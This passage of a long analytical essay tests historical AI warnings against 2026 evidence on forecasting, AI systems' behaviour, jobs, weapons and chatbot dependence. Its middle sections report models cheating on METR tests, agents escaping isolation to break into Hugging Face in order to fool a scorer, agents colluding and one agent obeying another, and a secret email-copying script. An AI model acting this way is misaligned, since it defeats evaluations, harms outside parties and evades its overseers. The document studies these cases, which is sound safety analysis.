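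There are good reasons to expect poor forecasts from all of them. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years must wait twenty years to find out. People are also better at predicting how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Chess after 1983 mostly needed hard work, whereas Moravec's computer needed a new idea. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later found, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), that explicit models did better than experts' judgment. But a model is reliable only about what it measures, as Moravec's correct forecast about hardware shows.

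### Experts who expected too little

More recent forecasts have often given dates that were too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, asked AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The AI experts expected it in 2030 and the forecasters in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

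In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays better than people by 2026, but chatbots were already writing good ones in 2023. They expected it to drive trucks better than people by 2027. Driverless trucks have carried freight in Texas since 2025, but only on selected routes, so that forecast looks too early. The researchers underestimated progress with text, which was easy to collect in enormous amounts, and overestimated progress in driving, where a rare mistake can kill someone.

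### Forecasts made in 2026

The dates people give now are further apart than they seem, because they are for different events. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has questions on two kinds of AGI. The weaker is a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on school mathematics and a test of common sense, and learn an old video game. The stronger must also pass a two-hour test by expert judges and assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so it needs a robot. In July 2026 the forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker and October 2032 for the stronger.

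The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about AI that is better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In results published in June 2026, the typical expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, or 2047 among the outstanding forecasters. The typical expert therefore gave only a 40 per cent chance, half of 80 per cent, that it would happen by 2050. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

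The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's programming. Its scenario "AI 2027" put this in early 2027, though its authors thought a later date at least as likely. In April 2026 the group estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. In March, METR had measured this length at 16 hours or more. At the group's estimated rate, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in mid-2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around September 2028.

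Like the one for chess, this calculation is much better than a guess about how hard intelligence is. But METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the trend could slow before 2028. Succeeding at programming tasks half the time is also far short of outperforming professionals in every occupation. The institute's dates, 21 and 24 years ahead, fall in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be very common, but the other forecasts give dates far too soon to fit the old joke.

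### Missed dates and the warnings themselves

A missed date is evidence about how hard something is to build. Suppose that in 1960 someone thought AGI was equally likely to be fairly easy, with an 80 per cent chance of arriving within fifty years, or hard, with a 10 per cent chance. Fifty years passed without it. That outcome had a 20 per cent chance if AGI was fairly easy and a 90 per cent chance if it was hard, so the probability that it was fairly easy falls from 50 per cent to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 per cent.

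Nobody can tell from the same calculation whether people could control such a machine, since someone could hold either view and expect the same trouble once it existed. In 1959 Good warned about what would happen after a capable enough machine was built, whenever that was. His reasons for fearing extermination would have been no stronger or weaker if he had guessed 2030 instead of 1972 to 1988.

Good's predicted dates and his argument for an intelligence explosion both assumed that greater machine intelligence would be easy to achieve. Sixty years of unexpected difficulty have weakened that argument. They have weakened Wiener's warning much less, because it does not depend on a machine being very intelligent.

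Predicted dates also matter because people act on them. Someone who believed Good's forecast of 1978 might have spent a career on safety methods for machines that nobody built. But a person who dismissed the danger in 2015, thinking AGI was generations away, may have lost a decade of useful preparation.

Waiting can never prove a warning wrong if it has no date. Such a warning has to be tested another way, such as by checking whether machines that can get around their instructions do so.

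## How the warnings about loss of control compare with AI systems today

By 2026, AI companies had systems that could work on a task for days with little supervision, and some of these systems had gone badly wrong. People could therefore begin to compare Wiener's and Good's arguments with real cases, though such comparisons can easily be unfair.

### How to compare an old warning with the record

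Suppose people published 2,000 remarks about intelligent machines in the 1960s, and each had a 1 per cent chance of resembling something that happened in 2026. About 20 would look prophetic even if none of the writers knew anything about the future, and those are the ones people would quote today. People often quote Good's sentence about an intelligence explosion, for example, but rarely mention his idea of a summit conference between American and Russian machines.

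Vague wording also makes the comparison harder. In his 1960 article, Wiener wrote that checkers programs which beat their programmers "most definitely escape" from the programmers' completely effective control. If that counts as loss of control, his warning had come true before he published it, and every later machine that surprised its makers confirms it again. The claim would then fit a game of checkers and a break-in at a company equally well, so we learn little about either from it.

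An event can also resemble a prediction without being much evidence for it. Suppose an event was 90 per cent likely if Wiener was right and 60 per cent likely if Samuel was right. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should, after seeing the event, put the odds at only 60 to 40 in Wiener's favour. Samuel also expected machines to work out steps their programmers hadn't foreseen, so an unforeseen step doesn't by itself show that he was wrong.

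It is fairer to take a whole argument and its best-known reply, and work out what each would lead us to expect. Some bias remains, since Wiener and Good are famous today partly because people who worry about AI looked for forerunners. The comparison can therefore test their arguments, but it can't show that people in 1960 were generally good at predicting the future.

### Wiener's wrong purpose

Wiener warned that the purpose people put into a machine might differ from what they actually wanted. The modern form of this problem is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal objective or score while defeating its purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates it with a boat-racing game from about ten years earlier. The program was supposed to finish the race, but it learned to hit the same targets repeatedly because it got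 points for them.

A program that learns only from the score will learn to circle in one spot if that earns more points than finishing. Suppose a boat that finishes hits 20 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 200. A boat that circles hits three targets every ten seconds, so it scores 1,800 in ten minutes.

Much more capable systems do the same sort of thing. In June 2026, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spoiled METR's attempt to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected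 answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of software.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
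| As success | over 270 hours | – |

To see why, suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds on 3 out of 10, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the four cheating attempts are left out, it succeeds on 3 out of 6, and its horizon is exactly 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 7 out of 10, and its horizon is longer than 16 hours. METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

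This fits Wiener's argument well. METR wanted to measure how capable the model was, which matters for safety, but the model raised its score in ways that made the score useless for that purpose.

The owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example asked for the wrong thing, whereas METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the tasks ruled out, so clearer wording might not have been enough. People now give a model its purpose by rewarding it during training and then by telling it in words what to do. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code became more common during one of its training runs, and that the training then reinforced them. A model trained this way can receive a good instruction and still tend to do what earned rewards in training.

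The wording does matter sometimes. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of later reports, describes an experiment in October 2026 by the company Trajectory Labs. The company asked AI agents for the official answers to mathematical problems that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. The sensible response was to say that there were no such problems, but about 40 agents instead began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the problem set, for confidential information. Over three hours, Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs said that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

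This is a good modern version of "The Monkey's Paw", although the researchers deliberately gave a foolish instruction. It shows what agents may do under such an instruction, but is little evidence of how often they misbehave under ordinary ones.

The record therefore supports Wiener's claim that effective machines will often pursue something other than what people wanted, but not the idea that this usually ends in disaster. OpenAI says that most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website, and the cheating in METR's tests meant that METR lost a measurement. Nobody yet knows whether better training can remove the problem. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken, which might help in the cases it has anticipated.

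### Wiener's delay

Wiener also argued that a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing. In that case, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of this so far.

In a test called ExploitGym, OpenAI had set its agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proved success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. To learn how dangerous its models were, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses for customers. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

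The agents probably couldn't have solved many of the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and some had no solution because the software's weakness couldn't be used in the way the task required. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages, and then to get onto the internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, studied what happened next. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board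 for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it, though some took part only briefly.

The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face had a narrow motive. Within hours they had found a general shortcut to the right answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answers properly, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents looking for solutions online, but also describes their interest in the scorer.

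People took much longer to understand this than the agents took to do it:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others during training | – |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw this and some of the messages |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service, then used it again after repairs | OpenAI's security staff fixed the service without grasping what the messages meant |
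| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible nine days after the attack began, and by then the attack had been over for a week. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The delay was about eight weeks if counted from late May, when a team first saw the warning signs.

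This is very close to what Wiener described. OpenAI could have switched off the test at any time, and the agents did not prevent it, but it lacked the information it needed to know that it should. The agents' speed also mattered, since on 11 July they went from a first opening in the early morning to running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers that afternoon.

But much of the delay came from more ordinary failures at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI also had a program that checks its agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on this test. The company claims that the program's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, people can narrow Wiener's gap by using fast machines to watch other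 fast machines, which he did not discuss in his article.

That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI evaluated its own safeguard after learning what to look for. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate the safeguards or the eight-week delay. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, and had to leave much of that work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

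Monitoring also depends on accurate records. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false results that agents had planted to test whether they could fool the scorer. The false results the researchers found were small and obvious, and agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning. Nobody knows how well the monitor would work against agents that did.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, who said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" and that such events could easily happen in financial markets. The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control in September as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Russell is right by that definition,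 since OpenAI was not reliably constraining its agents for about two weeks in July. By the stricter definition, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system, it was at most a brief and partial loss, because Hugging Face locked the agents out within about two and a half days and OpenAI began stopping the test on the day it got the alert.

Wiener's condition was that a machine's action be both fast and irrevocable, but this one could largely be undone. Neither this incident nor any other in 2026 shows that AI could cause human extinction. To do that, agents would have to keep control of computers after people discovered them, and find a way to use that control to kill people. The July agents did neither, and nothing in their messages suggests that they were trying to. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the incident "a major warning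 shot" and thought it might be the last. That worry is reasonable if later agents become better at avoiding notice, but it is a forecast that the events of July can't confirm.

### Good's explosion so far

Machines now do a lot of AI research, but for most of the time since 1959 they did very little, so nobody could test Good's idea of machines that design better machines.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. In September it published an R&D Automation Index, which tries to measure the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not independent evidence, and the jump might partly reflect how the models applied the word "leads".

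The share of the work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. Suppose the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time, while everything else took as long as before. The research would still take 74 per cent of the original time, so it would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent. Engineers call the limit set by the remaining work Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic had run into this limit because Claude produced code faster than people could review it.

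Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR later estimated, in November, that the pace had roughly doubled, but it measured something narrower. Even a real doubling would not settle Good's claim, because the pace could then level off, and his intelligence explosion requires it to keep rising.

Nine economists and AI researchers tried to work out when the pace would keep rising by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing they need to reach a given level of ability. By one measure it improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms affect the next improvements in two ways. They may make further ideas harder or easier to find, and they also make AI more capable, so that it can do more of the research. Progress then speeds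 up without any extra people or computers if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

A 1 per cent gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of new improvements by *a* per cent. It also makes AI *b* per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by *c* per cent. If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the total effect, *a* + *bc*, is 0.8 per cent. The rate of improvement then rises by less than efficiency does, so growth gradually slows. If AI becomes a better researcher and *c* rises to 0.9, the total is 1.2 per cent and growth speeds up.

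Good's argument lacks this condition, and Cunningham and colleagues quote his "unquestionably" as a mistake. Even if machines took over all of AI research, the total could still be below 1 if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. The total could also rise above 1 for a while and then fall, for example because researchers ran short of computers for experiments. Even a total that stays above 1 means only that growth keeps speeding up, which is a weaker claim than an explosion.

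Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI to speed up its own development in a self-sustaining way, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent a point since companies began to use coding agents, which would mean that AI has not yet met this condition. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent a point, but 4 times as productive at 15 per cent. The gain per point has been rising, however, and the estimate rests largely on what engineers say about how much the tools help them, so it could easily be too high or too low.

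Good was also wrong about how the change would begin. He expected a very short transition to exceedingly good machines, but machines became useful in stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote all their code by hand until 2023. They then used chatbots for short pieces of code, later agents that could edit whole files, and by 2026 agents that could direct other agents for hours. Businesses paid for each of these tools long before any of them could build its successor alone.

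People have therefore had several years to live with machines of middling intelligence, much as Good hoped. But the stages have been short, and gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a sudden change later, because a feedback loop can be weak for years before it passes the threshold.

Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does more of the work while people keep choosing the direction. In the third, AI builds its own successors. The company places itself in the second. METR thought in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. So the record supports Good's claim that machines would help to design better machines. His claim that an intelligence explosion must follow has no support yet, and nobody can test it properly until AI can do the research without people.

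### What is left of Samuel's reply

Samuel replied to Wiener that a machine has no will and can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

The last part is no longer true. The developers of a modern language model choose the text it learns from and the behaviour they reward, and training adjusts an enormous number of weights to make that behaviour more likely. Nobody writes a rule about when to contact other agents. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together using a tool it provided, and it believes the habit then spread to agents without the tool, which found their own channels. OpenAI had not told them how to do this and did not want them to.

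Samuel could amend his reply to say that a machine's intentions come from what people reward as well as from what they write down. Most of what happened in July fits that. The agents tried to pass the test because their training had rewarded passing tests.

Some of the agents' behavior fits the warnings less well. They sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and a few recruited volunteers for this. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own task and were collecting access and passwords that might help the group. In one case, an agent paused because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on.

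Omohundro's account does only a little better here. He argued that machines would seek resources and protect themselves because almost any goal requires it. He would have expected the password collecting, but not the agents that sacrificed their own runs. He could reply that an agent whose goal is the group's success has no reason to protect itself. That may be right, but then we can't use his argument to predict what a machine will protect.

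A modern defender of Samuel can point out that people brought about much of this. OpenAI told the agents to break into software, gave many of them tasks it had never seen a model solve, accidentally rewarded cheating during training, and left out its usual safeguards. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to attack other systems could fall more than 100-fold. This suggests that the tendency depended on the whole setup and that the designers could change it.

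Several people who looked at the incident drew a similar conclusion. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted the error and waited instead of resisting.

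This is a good argument against the idea of machines that rebel, and it leaves the responsibility with OpenAI, as Samuel would have wanted. But people, too, behave differently when their employer changes the rules, and we don't conclude that they have no will. The agents also responded differently to the same situation. Some read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to join, while others recognized that it was probably unauthorized and joined anyway. OpenAI had not given either group instructions about Hugging Face, so it is hard to argue that both were carrying out the programmer's intention.

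On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a stranger case, in which an agent whose working memory had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. It never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist hidden instructions in the text it reads, but isn't certain. Samuel may be right that such behaviour always comes from something people did, but that is less reassuring when they can't tell what it was.

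Samuel's denial would be hard to defend if a machine kept pursuing its own aim across many unrelated tasks, even after its makers had tried to train the aim away. The investigators of the July attack did not look for this, because their agreed scope excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. But METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

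## How the warnings about jobs, weapons and dependence compare with the record

Warnings about lost jobs and about handing decisions to computers are easier to check than Good's or Wiener's, because governments have counted the unemployed all along and researchers have begun to measure how people behave with chatbots.

### American jobs since 1964

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution told President Johnson in 1964 that machines were already causing mass unemployment. Akst notes that the unemployment rate had reached 7 per cent in the early 1960s. It was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The number of Americans with jobs has grown from about 69 million in 1964 to about 164 million now.

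The prediction also fails by the measure the committee preferred, which includes people who have given up looking for work and so are left out of the official unemployment rate. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that 6.9 million people were unemployed in November, and another 5.5 million wanted a job but weren't in the labour force. Together they make up about 7 per cent of everyone who had or wanted work. The committee's own estimate for 1964, eight million people, comes to about 10 per cent.

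Its members had drawn their conclusions from a few striking machines. The country had about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s, according to The American Interest. The national commission of 1966 looked at 36 large industries and thought 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next ten years. General Motors had begun using the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1961, but few manufacturers wanted one while labour was plentiful.

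A narrower fear proved much more accurate. The commission had worried that technical progress might leave "many of the unskilled and poorly educated" stranded. Akst reports that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent between 1969 and 2009, after inflation, and by 66 per cent for men who had not finished high school. Many of them had stopped working. Automation was only one cause, along with foreign trade and more competition for jobs, and economists still disagree about how much each contributed.

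### Young workers since ChatGPT

In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, and Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now.

Studies of whole economies have found little effect on jobs. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025) describes research at Yale and the Brookings Institution which found that the American mix of occupations changed about as fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release as it did after the arrival of office computers and the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States with similar results, but it also describes some harm in particular occupations. On one online marketplace, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release.

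The strongest evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, with 89 young workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start.

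Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers, which had been 15 per cent a year earlier, came mainly from employers hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them rather than help with them. This pattern would be expected if AI were the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and their own checks support that caution. The next table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for other differences between the occupations.

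| Difference allowed for | Remaining gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Education makes the largest difference, and it's hard to interpret. Graduates may be having trouble for some other reason, and AI would then appear to be the cause because exposed jobs tend to need a degree. Or AI may be hurting graduates' job prospects because universities teach the kind of written knowledge that language models have learned. The last figure is not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about 11 points, so it is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as in the first row. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, so ADP's figures may overstate what has happened in the country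 as a whole.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work instead. A manager who rarely sees a new employee finds it harder to supervise and train them, so an inexperienced person becomes a worse investment. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI, so a study of one can easily pick up the effect of the other. They examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI alone, a given increase in exposure went with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. When they included remote work, that shrank to 0.41 points. The effect of remote work shrank only from 1.69 to 1.42 points when they included AI.

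Others have reached the same conclusion from different evidence. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside.

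Yet allowing for remote work barely reduces the gap in the payroll data, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The two studies count different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow the number of young people employed, while Lambert and Schindler follow young people's share of new hires, which stays the same if firms hire fewer people of every age. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment. Remote work is a good explanation of how the decline began, but a less convincing one of why the gap was still widening in 2026, years after the shift to working from home, unless employers were very slow to react.

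In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to check whether unemployment had risen unusually among graduates aged 22 to 25. They compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, because unemployment in this group always jumps when a new class leaves college. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* gives the rate as 7.3 per cent, higher than the year before but within the normal range. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. They also found no significant rise when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

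This is consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't in an occupation exposed to AI, but isn't unemployed either. Employers have probably become less willing to hire beginners for office work, and AI is probably part of the reason, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from those of other causes.

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want additional experienced staff to supervise the machines, but managers expected to hire fewer of them too. In an experiment within the survey, managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new employee when the work required judgement. These are intentions,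 which may overstate what firms will do, just as managers in 1964 might have overestimated how many robots they would buy.

### Why the failure of 1964 proves little about AGI

People often cite the 1960s as proof that machines never cause lasting unemployment. But a fall in the human share of the work has very different effects depending on its size. If machines take over a fraction *s* of the hours needed to make something, then to keep everyone employed

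output must grow to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level

If machines do half the work, output must double to keep the same amount of work for people, which is quite possible when prices fall. If machines do 90 per cent, output must grow tenfold, and if they do 99 per cent, a hundredfold.

Past machines did only a limited part of most jobs, and people who lost work to them could move to work that machines couldn't do. Akst recounts that Americans moved from farms to factories and then to services. AGI could also do many of the jobs that displaced office workers would otherwise move to. The recovery of the 1960s is weak evidence about whether AGI will cause mass unemployment, because nobody had AGI then, and people on either side of the question would have expected the recovery.

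The record shows that people tend to underestimate how much others will buy and how long firms take to adopt new machines. Both are good reasons to doubt predictions that mass unemployment will come soon.

### Computers and the nuclear decision

In 1985, Paul Edwards feared that the Pentagon would give a machine partial control over launching nuclear weapons. Looking back in 2025, Kreitner thought replacing human judgement in this way still had a "seductive appeal".

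In the year Edwards wrote, the Soviet Union began operating a system called Perimeter, which came closer to his fear than anything he described. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership could not be reached, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but chose to leave the decision to officers. No country is known to have given a computer the final decision to launch nuclear weapons.

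Official policy now also supports human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the following month Congress made it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for positive human action. Russia was not a party to the agreement between Biden and Xi, and countries cannot inspect each other's launch software.

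These commitments also allow AI in the steps before the decision, such as working out whether an attack is under way. Stanislav Petrov doubted the alarm of 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles. An officer given a computer's conclusion without the details behind it would have less information with which to question it.

### AI in targeting

Armed forces have gone much further in using AI with conventional weapons. In February 2024, a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and people checked the software's suggestions.

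Such a check is less useful when it is rushed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could approve the whole list in 26 eight-hour days. The officers put the program's error rate at about 10 per cent, which would mean some 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts, who must verify each target themselves.

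In February 2025, an Associated Press investigation described more ordinary errors. An intelligence officer told reporters that translation software had confused an Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for "payment", and that the people checking the translation had at first missed the mistake.

Nobody outside these armies can say how many people died because of such mistakes, or whether officers without software would have made fewer. The number of civilian deaths a commander will accept is also a human choice. But if the officers' account is right, what happened closely resembles Johnson and Kobler's 1964 fear that officers would have no time to judge. Edwards had worried about a machine that decides alone, whereas on this account people in Gaza made every decision but hardly considered most of them.

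### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Weizenbaum had only anecdotes about ELIZA's users, but researchers can now study millions of people and run experiments.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI based the estimate on its own assessment of what users wrote, and conversations don't show whether someone is worse off.

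The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

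People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of others and depended on it more. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. The experiment could test the effects of the kind of chatbot and conversation, which were modest. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones but tended to make them less dependent. The voice versions seemed better than text at first, though the advantage faded among heavy users. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

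Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that a short conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The benefit may be small over time, however. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, in trials with 3,532 people. Users became most attached to a moderately friendly version, but a month of regular use did not discernibly improve users' psychological and social health.

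Weizenbaum was right that people become attached to a program even when they know it is one, and companies can design programs to strengthen that attachment. The trials don't support his stronger claim that brief exposure commonly makes normal people delusional. They also provide little evidence about people who are already very ill, who may be in the most danger but whom researchers usually exclude from such experiments.

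### How long the warnings came before the harm

| Warning | First measured harm | Delay | What governments did beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment (1964) | None so far | 62 years and counting | Did not guarantee incomes |
| Unskilled workers left behind (1966) | After the recession of 1973–74 | About 8 years | Some job training and regional aid, which did not last |
| A computer in the nuclear decision (1983–85) | None known | Over 40 years | Promised human control, from 2022 |
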